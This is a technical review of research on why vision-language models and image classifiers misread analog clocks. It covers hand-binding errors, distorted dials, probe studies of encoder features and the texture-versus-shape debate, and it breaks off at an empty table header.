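Image generators can also confuse the two hands, since they have to draw each one with the right length in the right direction. When Cazzaniga asked 20 generators for clocks showing specific times, they swapped the hands on 5% of the dials if the prompt gave the time in digits and on 8% if it described in words where each hand should go.

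One possible cause is that the vision encoder loses track of which properties belong together. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, tested this with pictures of 18 coloured shapes. They trained small networks, called probes, to work out from an encoder's output which combinations of colour and shape were present. If $O$ is the set of objects in the picture and $Z$ is the encoder's output, the share of binding information that the output preserves is

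$$\beta = 1 - \frac{H(O \mid Z)}{H(O)},$$

where $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the objects before seeing the output and $H(O \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A score of 1 means that the output identifies every object.

In DINOv2-Large, a widely used encoder, the single list of numbers that summarises the whole picture preserved 48.5% of this information, while the lists for the individual patches together preserved 92.2%. Vision-language models usually pass all the patch lists to the language part, so the information may well get there. But as Huang and colleagues point out, a probe shows only that the information is present, not that a model uses it.

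They also found that encoders preserve less binding information when objects partly hide each other, and that a version of the encoder CLIP preserved more when it took larger images. Both findings could matter for clocks, where the hands cross near the centre and may be only a few pixels wide. However, the experiments used separate objects with a few fixed colours and shapes, whereas a clock hand can point in any direction.

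Assouel and colleagues studied the language part of Qwen2-VL, which comes after the encoder. They gave the model a grid of coloured shapes and a caption describing all but one of them, and had it complete the caption. The model first found the missing object's position, then used that position to retrieve its colour and shape. When the researchers swapped two objects' positions in the model's internal signals, the model gave the other object's colour in 93 to 99% of cases.

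These position signals were weaker when the objects shared colours or shapes. On grids of nine objects, accuracy was 99% when every object had its own colour and shape, but 89% when objects shared them. On grids of sixteen, it fell from 79% to 59%. Replacing the weak signals with stronger ones from the easier pictures recovered about half of the lost accuracy, which is good evidence that the weak signals caused part of the problem.

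Clock hands could be difficult for this method. They are usually the same colour and similar in shape, and they start from the same point, so position separates them less clearly than it separates shapes in a grid. The altered hands shown to GPT-4.1 may have been even more alike than ordinary ones. But nobody has looked for these position signals while a model reads a clock, and OpenAI has not released GPT-4.1 in a form that would let outsiders look.

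People also make binding errors when they see a picture too briefly, and they avoid them by attending to one object at a time. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model that read 6% of the clock photographs, to do something similar. Before answering a question about a picture, it wrote down the coordinates, colour and shape of the objects one by one. They trained another copy to answer directly.

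Both copies learned to find a target, such as a blue H, among 49 distractors. Only the copy that listed the objects still did well when the pictures contained more targets and new combinations of colour and shape. In a counting task, the researchers trained both copies on pictures with up to ten objects and tested them on pictures with more. The accuracy of the copy that answered directly fell to 0% on the larger numbers, while the other still counted well. A model reading a clock could similarly describe the length and tip of each hand before working out the time, but Haputhanthri and colleagues did not test this.

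A model can swap the hands without making a binding error. It might fail to see that one hand is longer, or it might see both hands correctly and apply the wrong rule, such as looking for a thick hand when both are thin. In Fuego's trials, swaps almost disappeared when the hands had different colours and the prompt explained the colours, so those models could connect a colour to a direction. They probably had trouble judging or using length and thickness.

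Asking a model where the shorter hand points would help separate these explanations. If it answers correctly but still gives the swapped time, it has identified the shorter hand's direction but treated that hand as the minute hand. If it gives the longer hand's direction, it has either misjudged the lengths or attached them to the wrong hands. Cazzaniga asked AI readers this kind of question to check generated clocks, and it would also work for the thin, arrow-tipped hands that GPT-4.1 confused.

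## Turning a hand's direction into a time

A reader who has told the two hands apart still has to turn each hand's direction into a number. The formulas for a round dial give the wrong time if the dial is bent or tilted.

### Stretching a dial moves the numerals along with the hands

Suppose we stretch a picture of a clock to twice its width. Every point on the dial ends up twice as far to the left or right of the centre, at the same height as before. If a hand stood at an angle $\theta$ from the 12, it now appears at an angle $\varphi$ in the same quarter of the dial, where

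$$\tan\varphi = 2\tan\theta.$$

A minute hand on the five-minute mark moves from 30° to 49°, which on a round dial would mean 8 minutes. But the numeral 1 moves with it, so the hand still points at the 1, and anyone who goes by the numerals will read five minutes.

The stretch also spaces the numerals unevenly. The 1 is 49° from the 12, the 2 is another 25° on, and the 3 another 16°. A reader can allow for this by finding the numerals on either side of a hand and judging how far the hand has moved from one to the other. On this dial, that method is off by at most half a minute, while dividing the hand's angle by 6 is off by up to three and a quarter minutes.

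The hour hand causes larger errors. At 1:40 it stands at 50°, which the stretch changes to 67°, past the 2 on a round dial. The minute hand moves from 240° to 254°. A reader who applies the round-dial formulas will get 2:42, about an hour late. The formulas give the wrong hour at 37% of all times, and the average error is about 23 minutes.

GPT-4.1's average error on bent dials was also 23 minutes. The close match is luck, since our result depends on how far we stretch the dial, but failing to correct the angles could produce errors of that size.

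A tilted dial looks narrower, and its nearer half looks larger than its farther half. A watch draped over a branch is even harder to read, because the distortion varies from point to point and the hands may curve. No single formula corrects this distortion, but the numerals and minute marks still show where each hand points.

### A specialised reader that straightens the dial first

*It's About Time* (Yang, Xie and Zisserman, 2021; presented at a conference in 2022) introduced ItsAboutTime, a specialised clock reader that straightens the picture of a tilted clock before reading it. Güzelant and colleagues still use it. An object detector first finds the clock and crops the picture around it. A convolutional network then estimates eight numbers that describe how the viewpoint differs from a frontal one, and the program uses them to redraw the dial as if seen from the front, with the 12 at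 the top. Finally, a second network chooses one of 720 labels, one for each minute in twelve hours.

Yang and colleagues trained the reader on computer-drawn clocks and tested it on photographs, counting an answer as correct if the hour was right and the minutes were within one. On clocks from COCO, a public photograph collection, adding tilted clocks to the training images raised accuracy from 16.3% to 47.8%. Adding the straightening network later raised it only from 57.9% to 59.6%. Training on tilted clocks apparently helped more than explicit correction, although the network had somewhat less room to help because the reader could already handle many tilts by then. Further training on time-lapse videos of clocks brought accuracy to 82.9%.

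An older program looks for straight edges and measures their angles. It read 9.7% of the same cropped COCO clocks correctly, compared with 80.0% for ItsAboutTime. Besides tilt, the program had trouble with blur, shadows and ornate designs, which hide the edges of the hands.

This kind of straightening can't correct the bends in a soft watch. A change of viewpoint keeps straight lines straight, so no choice of the eight numbers will flatten a curved dial. ItsAboutTime also failed on unusual artistic designs, clocks that run backwards and 24-hour clocks.

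The clock reader's accuracy on ordinary photographs is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues report 77 to 80% on three sets of images, but Choi and colleagues got only 18.5% from the same reader on photographs from the same three sources, even though they counted answers within two minutes as correct. A difference in how the two teams cropped the clocks might explain the gap. Even at 18.5%, the reader was three times as accurate as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best of the untrained vision-language models in that test.

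### The same time under a different camera and light

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *State Beyond Appearance*, tested whether vision-language models give the right answer when the dial state stays the same and only the picture changes. They generated images of clocks in four conditions: clean images with only mild variation, images with the camera moved, images with changed lighting and added reflections and blur, and images with both kinds of change. The main score counted only answers that matched the time exactly, but they also scored three of the models with some tolerance.

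| Model | Images | Exact | Within 1 minute | Within 5 minutes | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | Clean | 20.1% | 39.4% | 63.6% | 32 minutes |
| Molmo2-8B | Combined | 16.1% | 18.0% | 29.8% | 81 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Clean | 6.3% | 22.0% | 41.0% | 63 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Combined | 3.1% | 13.6% | 25.4% | 73 minutes |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Clean | 5.1% | 16.8% | 40.4% | 54 minutes |
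| Qwen3-VL-4B | Combined | 2.0% | 8.2% | 17.2% | 100 minutes |

Scores that count only exact answers understate how well the models read clocks. On clean images, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact time for 6.3% of the clocks but came within one minute on 22%. It was therefore about equally likely to be exactly right, one minute early or one minute late. The 22% is also more consistent with the 32.2% that Gemini scored on ClockBench.

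Some errors were too large to be near misses. Gemini was more than five minutes off on 59% of the clean clocks, and those readings must have been wrong by about an hour and three quarters on average to produce its mean error of 63 minutes. Many of them must have had the wrong hour, because Gemini either swapped the hands or badly misjudged the hour hand.

Molmo2-8B, a small open model, did best on clocks. The original Molmo was trained on a set of synthetic clocks, which may have helped its successor too. Molmo2-8B's scores on the combined images are odd because they would require almost every answer within one minute of the correct time to be exact. The scores that allow a margin of error may come from a different sample of images.

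Changing the lighting hurt accuracy about as much as changing the viewpoint. Gemini's exact score fell from 6.3% to 4.3% when the camera moved and to 4.6% when the lighting changed. Lighting doesn't change the angles in the picture, so a failure to correct for tilt can't be the whole problem. Reflections and blur may have hidden parts of the hands. Hu and colleagues found similar drops on pointer gauges, where Gemini fell from 13.8% on clean images to 8.7% on combined ones.

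### Pointers that stop short of the labels

Even on an undistorted dial, the length of a hand can affect how well a model judges its direction. The blogger Fuego tested this in May 2026 in experiments on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. In one experiment, the letters A to S were spaced 10° apart around a half-circle. A line ran from the centre towards the letters, and the model had to say which one it pointed at. Fuego used 37 directions and three line lengths, and ran every combination five times on each model.

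| Length of the line | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the letters | 100% | 94% |
| Three quarters of the way | 51% | 47% |
| Half of the way | 53% | 27% |

Opus was right in all 185 trials when the line reached the letters, but in only about half when it stopped short, even though the line's direction was the same. Fuego concludes that the models are poor at extending a line beyond its tip. This plausibly explains most of the errors, but not all. For a few of the shortest lines, Opus named the letter directly opposite the correct one, an error of 180° that extending a line slightly crookedly would not produce.

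Fuego found the same effect on clocks with a single hand. When the hand was long and thin, all the readings were within 15° of the correct direction, but when it was short and thick, only 42% were. The hour hand on most clocks is short and thick, so a model will tend to misjudge its direction.

These results suggest that the models read the label beside the pointer's tip instead of measuring an angle. This method should work well on a stretched dial if the hands reach the numerals, because the numerals move with the hands. It should fail when the hands are short, even on a round dial. GPT-4.1 was usually accurate on ordinary clocks but much less accurate on bent ones. It therefore probably relied more on the usual layout of a dial, though differences between the test images could also have mattered.

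### Why 7:45 becomes 8:45

The models also misread clocks with long hour hands. Fuego drew ten clocks on which both hands reached the numerals and showed each one to Sonnet and Opus five times. Each model read only 29 of the 50 correctly, partly because it swapped the hands. Making the hour hand red and wide and the minute hand blue and thin removed nearly all the swaps and raised Sonnet's score to 43 and Opus's to 38.

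In the remaining errors, the models gave the hour of the numeral nearest the hour hand instead of the last one the hand had passed. Both models read 7:45 as 8:45 and 11:40 as 12:40, and Sonnet read 5:50 as 6:50 in three of five trials. In each case, the hour hand had covered at least two thirds of the distance to the next numeral.

Fuego calls this an error of convention, because the models could explain the rule correctly in words. To test this, Fuego added a reminder that the hour is the numeral the hand has most recently passed. With the reminder, Sonnet read 5:50 correctly in every trial, and both models did the same for 11:40. But both models also began reading 1:15 as 12:15 in every trial. Overall, Sonnet fell from 43 correct answers to 41 and Opus rose from 38 to 40, changes too small to mean much.

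The new error suggests a different explanation. At 7:45 the hour hand is 7.5° short of the 8, and at 1:15 it is 7.5° past the 1. A model might detect which numeral the hand is near but not which side of it the hand is on. Without the reminder, it would give the nearest numeral as the hour, which is wrong at 7:45. With the reminder, it would go back one numeral, which corrects 7:45 but makes 1:15 wrong. In that case, the models have learned the rule but can't apply it reliably without detecting which side of the numeral the hand is on.

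A reader can avoid this difficulty by using the minutes. If the minute hand shows $m$ minutes, the hour hand must have moved $m/2$ degrees past its numeral, so the hour is

$$h = \text{round}\left(\frac{\theta_{\text{hour}} - m/2}{30}\right),$$

where 0 stands for 12. Suppose that at 7:45 a reader places the hour hand exactly on the 8, at 240°. Dividing by 30 gives 8. Subtracting 22.5° first gives 217.5°, and dividing that by 30 gives 7.25, which rounds to 7. With the minutes known, this method gives the right hour as long as the estimate of the hour hand is less than 15° off. Dropping the fraction, by contrast, allows a forward error of less than 7.5° at 7:45, and less at times closer to the next hour.

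### Clocks with the same time can look different to the encoder

A model might misjudge a hand's direction because its vision encoder doesn't record the direction precisely, or because its language part doesn't use what the encoder recorded. Hu and colleagues looked for the fault in the visual features of Qwen3-VL-4B, the numbers its vision encoder produces for each image. They checked whether images showing the same time from different viewpoints and in different lighting had similar features.

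For 77% of the images, the image with the most similar features showed the same time. A second measure, the silhouette score, compares groups of images. If $a$ is an image's average distance to the others with the same time, and $b$ is its average distance to the images of the closest other time, the score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

A score near 1 means that images of the same time form tight, separate groups, while a score near 0 means that the groups overlap. Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 0.07. Times a minute apart, such as 12:00 and 12:01, were especially hard to separate. Hu and colleagues conclude that the features group clocks more by appearance than by dial state.

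That conclusion reasonably describes which images the encoder treats as alike, but it doesn't mean that the encoder has lost information about the time. Changing the lighting alters nearly every pixel, while moving a hand by a minute alters only a few, so lighting can dominate the overall distance between two sets of features even if some of the numbers in them record the hand's direction precisely. The 77% figure shows that the features contain a good deal of information about the time.

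### Vision-language models can do worse than their own encoders

*Hidden in plain sight*, by Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), compares the answers of vision-language models with what their encoders can achieve alone. This team is different from the one that tested GPT-4.1 on bent clocks. One of the tasks, which resembles Hu and colleagues' test, shows two pictures of the same scene from different viewpoints or in different light. One point is marked in the first picture and four in the second, and the model has to choose which of the four marks the same spot as the first.

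To test the encoder alone, the researchers compared its features at the marked point with its features at each candidate and picked the closest match. With the encoder DINOv2, this gave the right answer 81.9% of the time. A vision-language model built on the same encoder was right 17.0% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. With blank images in place of the pictures, it scored 25.1%. On most tasks, the models tended to choose the same letters whether they were given the real pictures or blank ones.

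The visual information usually survived most of the way through the language part, but the models failed to use it. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues also trained the encoder, the connecting layer and the language part separately on each task, adjusting the same number of weights each time. Training the language part helped most.

Most of these experiments used older models whose encoders stayed unchanged while developers connected them to a language model. Three models in wider use, whose encoders were trained along with the rest, showed the same kind of drop. The multiple-choice format also adds a step, since the model must match each letter to a point in the picture. None of the tasks required a precise angle, which a clock reader needs.

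### How precisely encoders record angles

Shorter pointers provide a more direct comparison. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) uses a picture in which a short line inside a circle points towards a column of 11 dots on the other side. If extended, the line would hit the top dot. The researchers trained probes to recover the line's angle from the features of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, much as Huang and colleagues did for coloured shapes.

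The probes were off by 2.4° on average at the point where the language part receives the image. On a minute hand, that is less than half a minute. A similar probe found the right dot to within 0.7 dots, but the model's own answers were off by 4.2 dots when it counted from the top and 5.6 when it counted from the bottom. Watanabe and colleagues also checked which answer ranked highest at each of the language part's 64 layers. The correct digit, 1, ranked highest around layers 35 to 45, but later layers replaced it with answers centred on 5.

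This is good evidence that the encoder kept the direction and the language part failed to report it. It is weaker evidence for a specific bias in how models extend lines, because the correct dot was at the top of the column. A model that always chose the middle dot would be five dots off, about as far as Qwen was. People did badly too, with only 6 of 131 choosing the correct dot. Extending a line across an empty picture is evidently harder than reading a short hour hand, which has a dial around it.

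Shkolnikov (2026), in *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?*, found a similar gap with photographs of hands. A probe estimated the bend of the finger joints from the features of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with an error of 7.3°, while the model's best written answers were off by 20°. This gap probably exaggerates the problem, because the probe had learned the usual range of joint angles from 6,400 labelled images. If the angles roughly follow a bell curve, always giving the average would produce an error of 9 or 10°, half that of the written answers. The model may therefore have been poorly calibrated to the scale of the angles, as well as unable to use the angle information in its features. After fine-tuning on 2,000 images, its written answers had an error of 7.5°.

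To correct for a tilted dial, a model also needs to know how it slopes away from the camera. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports that a probe can recover a surface's slant from the features that enter the language part, even though the model's answers do not reflect it. In *CueClash* (2026), probes on the same kind of features in two Qwen3-VL models recovered most of the variation in depth. So a model could misread a tilted clock as if it faced the camera directly, even when its features contain the tilt.

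### Finer angles are harder for both parts

*Response Wide Shut?* (2025), however, found that vision encoders themselves were poor at capturing how things are arranged in a picture, which lowered the models' scores on spatial questions. If the encoder doesn't record an arrangement, the language part can't recover it.

The answer may depend on how much precision a task requires. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested models on pairs of pictures showing an object before and after it turned. The models could usually tell whether the object had turned. When they had to estimate the angle roughly, a probe on the last layer of the language part beat their own answers by 17 to 19 points, so the models had information they didn't use. When they had to give the exact angle, the probe and the answers were both poor and only about a point apart, so the precise angle was hard to recover from that layer.

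Reading a clock requires both kinds of judgement, because a model must place the hour hand among twelve numerals and judge the minute hand's direction to within a few degrees. Models may therefore get the hour wrong because the language part misuses an adequate estimate of direction, and the minute wrong because the estimate is too coarse.

Training experiments don't settle the matter. Hu and colleagues found that training only the visual part helped more than either of their other training stages alone, raising Qwen3-VL-4B's exact score on the combined clocks from 2% to 7%. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues got the largest gains from training the language part. Hu and colleagues' comparison is less even, because they used different amounts and kinds of data in each stage. Training an encoder can also make a hand's direction easier for the language part to use, even if the encoder's output already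 contained it. A more direct test would train a probe to read each hand's direction on tilted clocks and compare its estimates with the times the same model gives.

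## Texture, outline and the arrangement of parts

Reading the time on a clock requires judging angles precisely, but an image classifier might identify a clock without using angles. A few numerals on a curved rim could be enough, in which case a distorted clock would keep its label as long as those small patterns survived, even if its outline changed. Since 2018, researchers have tested what classifiers use by altering an object's surface, outline or arrangement of parts and checking whether the label changes.

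### Outline against texture

In their 2018 paper on convolutional networks (CNNs), *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made cue-conflict images, which combine the outline of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. A classifier that relies on outline should label that image "cat", and one that relies on texture should label it "elephant".

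The researchers started with 160 photographs of single objects on a white background and 48 photographs of textures. These covered 16 categories: cats, dogs, bears, birds, elephants, cars, trucks, boats, bicycles, airplanes, clocks, chairs, bottles, knives, ovens and keyboards. They used only photographs that four standard classifiers labelled correctly, so an error on a combined image could not come from a source photograph that the classifiers couldn't recognise.

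To combine two photographs they used style transfer, a technique that relies on a trained convolutional network. Each feature in such a network responds to a certain pattern, such as a stripe or a curve. If $F_i(p)$ is the response of feature $i$ at position $p$, the technique describes a texture by how strongly each pair of features responds in the same places:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_i(p)\,F_j(p).$$

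Because the sum runs over all positions, $G$ records which patterns a picture contains but not where they are. A program then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its $G$ is close to that of the elephant skin, while keeping the network's responses at each position close to those for the cat photograph. The result has the cat's contours and the elephant's wrinkles.

Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each of the 256 pairings of an outline category with a texture category, 1,280 in total. They left out the 80 whose outline and texture came from the same category. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The classifiers chose among their usual 1,000 labels, which the researchers grouped into the same 16 categories. Shape bias counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

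$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{outline}}}{N_{\text{outline}} + N_{\text{texture}}}.$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, while the four classifiers ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that researchers still use as a reference point, scored 22.1%, so nearly four in five of its counted answers matched the texture.

Geirhos and colleagues plot the results for each category but give no number for clocks. The clock images are hard to interpret anyway, because a clock has no characteristic surface in the way that an elephant does. The researchers instead used a photograph of many clocks on display in a shop, so the "texture" is full of small round dials. A classifier that answers "clock" for an airplane covered in these dials may be recognising the shape of a small clock, but the test counts its answer as a texture response.

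### Training on restyled images

Texture bias could come from the design of convolutional networks or from the photographs used to train them. To find out which, Geirhos and colleagues restyled every picture in ImageNet to look like a randomly chosen painting. An object's texture then no longer helped to predict its label, but its outline usually still did. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, so the network's design does not make texture bias inevitable.

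The researchers also tested each network on the other kind of picture. The table gives the share of pictures whose correct label was among the network's five best guesses.

| Training pictures | Tested on photographs | Tested on restyled pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 92.9% | 16.4% |
| Restyled pictures | 82.6% | 79.0% |

The network did poorly on restyled pictures when trained on photographs, but fairly well on photographs when trained on restyled pictures. A classifier trained on photographs might therefore fail to label a clock in an oil painting, even if the dial is perfectly round.

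Training on both kinds of picture avoided most of the loss on photographs. It also reduced errors on 13 of 15 kinds of image damage, including noise, fog and low contrast.

### Where newer models stand

Those four classifiers date from 2012 to 2015, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested vision-language models of the GPT-4V generation on the same cue-conflict images, with the 16 categories as multiple-choice options. Their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. CLIP, the vision encoder in many of these models, scored about 60% on its own. All of these scores were well above ResNet-50's and well below people's.

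Because vision-language models take instructions, the researchers also asked some of them to identify either the shape or the texture, and had another language model search for more effective wording. Depending on the prompt, shape bias ranged from 49% to 72%, while accuracy changed little. People also struggle to follow such instructions. When Geirhos and colleagues told people to go by texture, about 70% of the counted answers still matched the outline.

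For three of the models, Gavrikov and colleagues could also see the probability of each answer, and one answer usually received nearly all of it. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a small open model, the answers matching the outline and the texture were the two most probable in only 17.7% of cases. The vision encoder's output contained information about both cues, but the language part of the model mostly discarded one of them.

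In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested newer open models, including Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4, on seven other conflicts. The one closest to outline against texture combined the coarse light and dark areas of one picture with the fine detail of another. People named the coarse picture 79.5% of the time, but no model did so more than 61.0%, and the Gemma 4 models named the fine-detail picture more often. Fine detail includes thin contours as well as surface patterns, so this result does not show a texture bias.

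Gavrikov and colleagues tried to steer four models with prompts. Prompts that named the left or right half of a picture worked almost every time, but the best prompts for coarse structure raised the share of coarse answers to at most 67.5%. For two of the models, the researchers then trained a few extra inputs that went into the vision encoder along with the image patches, and left the models themselves unchanged. These inputs raised the share to about 99%. Telling a current model to look at an object's overall shape may therefore achieve little, even if other methods could make the model use it.

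Newly trained networks still show texture bias. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* reports that standard vision encoders trained on a small version of ImageNet favoured texture on cue-conflict images, and that adding language to the training shifted them towards shape.

The evidence in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) comes from one small set of images, so it may not apply to large models.

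### Removing one cue at a time

A cue-conflict image shows which cue wins when two cues disagree. It does not show which cue a classifier needs in an ordinary photograph. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. They used 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 everyday categories, and altered them in four ways:

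- To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles.
- To disrupt local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
- To weaken texture, they applied a filter that smooths fine surface detail but keeps strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people also took the test. The table shows how much of their normal accuracy people and classifiers kept after each change.

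| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. They also conclude that better training greatly reduces the reliance on local shape. CLIP's results were close to those of people on every measure.

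In a picture 224 pixels wide, the larger tiles are about 75 pixels across and the smaller ones about 37. ResNet-50 with standard training worked with the larger tiles but not the smaller ones, so the "local" pieces it needed seem to have been big enough to hold a distinctive part of the object, though not the whole object.

### Why the two tests disagree

Suppose a classifier can recognise a cat from either its fur or its ears, but gives more weight to fur. It will call a cat with elephant skin an elephant, but may still recognise a cat with blurred fur by its ears. It would look biased towards texture in the first test and hardly dependent on it in the second, and both results would be correct.

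Burgert and colleagues also argue that cue-conflict images favour texture. The texture photographs contain contours, as the picture of clocks for sale does, and style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) provide good evidence for the second point in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. When they removed the texture from the background, shape bias rose substantially across 86 networks. For ordinary networks, it rose about as much as it did from training on restyled pictures.

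However, Burgert and colleagues' comparison is somewhat uneven, because by their own measures the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in a picture, while shuffling the small tiles left less than a fifth of the shape. ResNet-50 might have kept less than 80% of its accuracy if the filter had been stronger. Shuffling also creates false edges where the tiles meet. The comparison with people is more convincing, because they saw the same altered pictures as the model. ResNet-50 was 18 points behind them when the filter weakened texture and 49 points behind when shuffling disrupted local shape.

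The dispute is partly about whether to call a small pattern, such as a patch of numerals on a dial, texture or local shape. Both teams found that ResNet-50 with standard training depends heavily on patterns of this size and much less on an object's overall shape.

### Separate scores for shape and texture

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both tests. They found that people asked to name both cues in a cue-conflict image recognised the outline 78% of the time but the texture 42%. People's 96% shape bias may therefore be partly due to their failure to recognise some textures.

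Kim and colleagues put shape and texture in separate images. The shape images show an object's contours as white lines on black, and the texture images show rearranged pieces of an object's interior. They chose ten categories with distinctive shapes, including clocks, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries. People recognised 99% of the shape images and 87% of the texture images.

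The researchers scored classifiers by where the correct label came in their ranking of all labels. If $r_i$ is the rank of the correct label for image $i$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}.$$

A correct first guess scores 1, a correct second guess scores 1/2, and so on. The table compares four versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in their training.

| Training | Shape score | Texture score | Shape bias on cue-conflict images |
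|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| One modern recipe | 0.83 | 0.67 | 21% |
| Photographs and restyled pictures | 0.73 | 0.51 | 37% |
| Resistance to tiny, deliberate pixel changes | 0.43 | 0.50 | 74% |

The standard version recognised shape and texture about equally well. The modern recipe made it much better at recognising contours but also better at recognising textures, so its shape bias did not rise. The last version had by far the highest shape bias but the lowest shape score. A high shape bias therefore doesn't mean that a classifier recognises shapes well.

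The balance between these two scores depends on which categories Kim and colleagues chose, because they tested shape on objects with distinctive shapes and texture on objects with distinctive textures. With less distinctive categories, the effects of training became mixed. Their definition of shape also includes distinctive parts inside the outline, so a clock's hands and numerals probably count as shape along with its rim.

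### Classifiers that use only small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built classifiers that cannot use the arrangement of parts at all. These BagNets are variants of ResNet-50 that score each small patch of a picture separately. The total score for label $k$ is the average over all $P$ patches:

$$s_k = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} s_k(x_p),$$

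where $x_p$ is the patch at position $p$. Rearranging the patches leaves the average unchanged.

A BagNet using patches 33 pixels wide, each covering about 2% of the picture, had the correct label among its five best guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Most ImageNet photographs evidently contain enough small patterns to identify the label, so training on them does little to make a network learn how parts fit together.

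An ordinary ResNet-50 differs from a BagNet in more than patch size. When Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested both on restyled pictures, ResNet-50 reached 79.0% accuracy and the BagNet 48.9%, so ResNet-50 can learn to use larger structures when small patterns stop being reliable. ResNet-50 also did badly when Burgert and colleagues cut pictures into 37-pixel tiles, although each tile was larger than a BagNet's patch. Unless the false edges made by the cuts caused all of that drop, ResNet-50 must have been using structures that the cuts destroyed.

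### Scrambled silhouettes

A silhouette shows an object's outline but not its surface. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) reports that networks classified silhouettes better than photographs of glass ornaments, but much worse than people did. Glass ornaments have many contours inside the outline, from reflections and the far side of the glass. Baker and colleagues suggest that the networks did not distinguish the contour that bounds the object from the others.

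They then took silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly and altered them in two ways, as described in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same group. In one experiment they scrambled the positions of an object's parts, which destroyed its overall shape but kept many of its local edges. In the other they altered the silhouettes but kept the overall shape. A network that relies on overall shape should make more errors on the scrambled silhouettes than on the others. The group concludes that the networks clearly use local features of a contour but seem to have no access to the overall shape.

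In a 2022 study, Baker and Elder cut silhouettes in half across the middle, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves. Doshi and colleagues point out that this does not change symmetrical shapes, which include the outline of a round clock. Silhouettes in general are a poor way to test clocks, because a round wall clock without its dial is just a black disc.

### The same pieces in two arrangements

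Doshi and colleagues devised a test that preserves both surface texture and local edges. It uses visual anagrams, which are sets of 16 square tiles that form one animal in one order and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant.

The researchers made the anagrams with an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in steps. At each step, the generator computed one set of changes to make the picture look more like a wolf, and another to make the picture with its tiles rearranged look more like an elephant. The researchers put the second set back in the original tile order and added it to the first. After many steps, the same tiles formed a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

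The test has 72 pairs of pictures drawn from nine kinds of animal. A network scores a point only if it names both pictures in a pair correctly. Guessing would achieve this about 1.2% of the time. A network that always responds to the tiles would give the same answer for both pictures and score nothing.

| Network | Pairs with both animals correct |
|---|---|
| BagNets | 1.4–5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
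| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on captions | 77.8% |

The best networks approached the human score. BagNets did little better than guessing, so the seams between tiles do not give the answer away.

The two versions of ViT-B/16 are the most useful comparison because they have the same basic design and are about equally accurate on ImageNet, at 76% and 75%. The one trained on captions solved more than three times as many anagrams as the other, so training matters a great deal here, even between models with similar ImageNet accuracy.

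Training on restyled pictures greatly raised shape bias but hardly improved the anagram score, so a network can learn to ignore texture without learning how an object's parts fit together.

Doshi and colleagues also looked at how DINOv2 solves the anagrams. Its score fell sharply when they let image patches in a middle layer exchange information only with patches up to two steps away, but hardly changed when they allowed only exchanges over longer distances. Recognising the arrangement evidently depends on combining information from distant parts of the picture.

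This is strong evidence about arrangement, but only for a narrow set of pictures, since every object is an animal in a similar painted style. The set is also small enough that a single pair changes the score by 1.4 percentage points.

### What this predicts for distorted clocks

Gently bending a dial changes its outline but keeps its surface, its numerals and most of its small edges. Thin, arrow-tipped hands keep the outline and nearly all of the surface the same, but change the small part that shows the time. The experiments on classifiers suggest that these changes affect naming the object and reading the time differently.

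| Change to the clock | Expected effect on naming | Expected effect on reading | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
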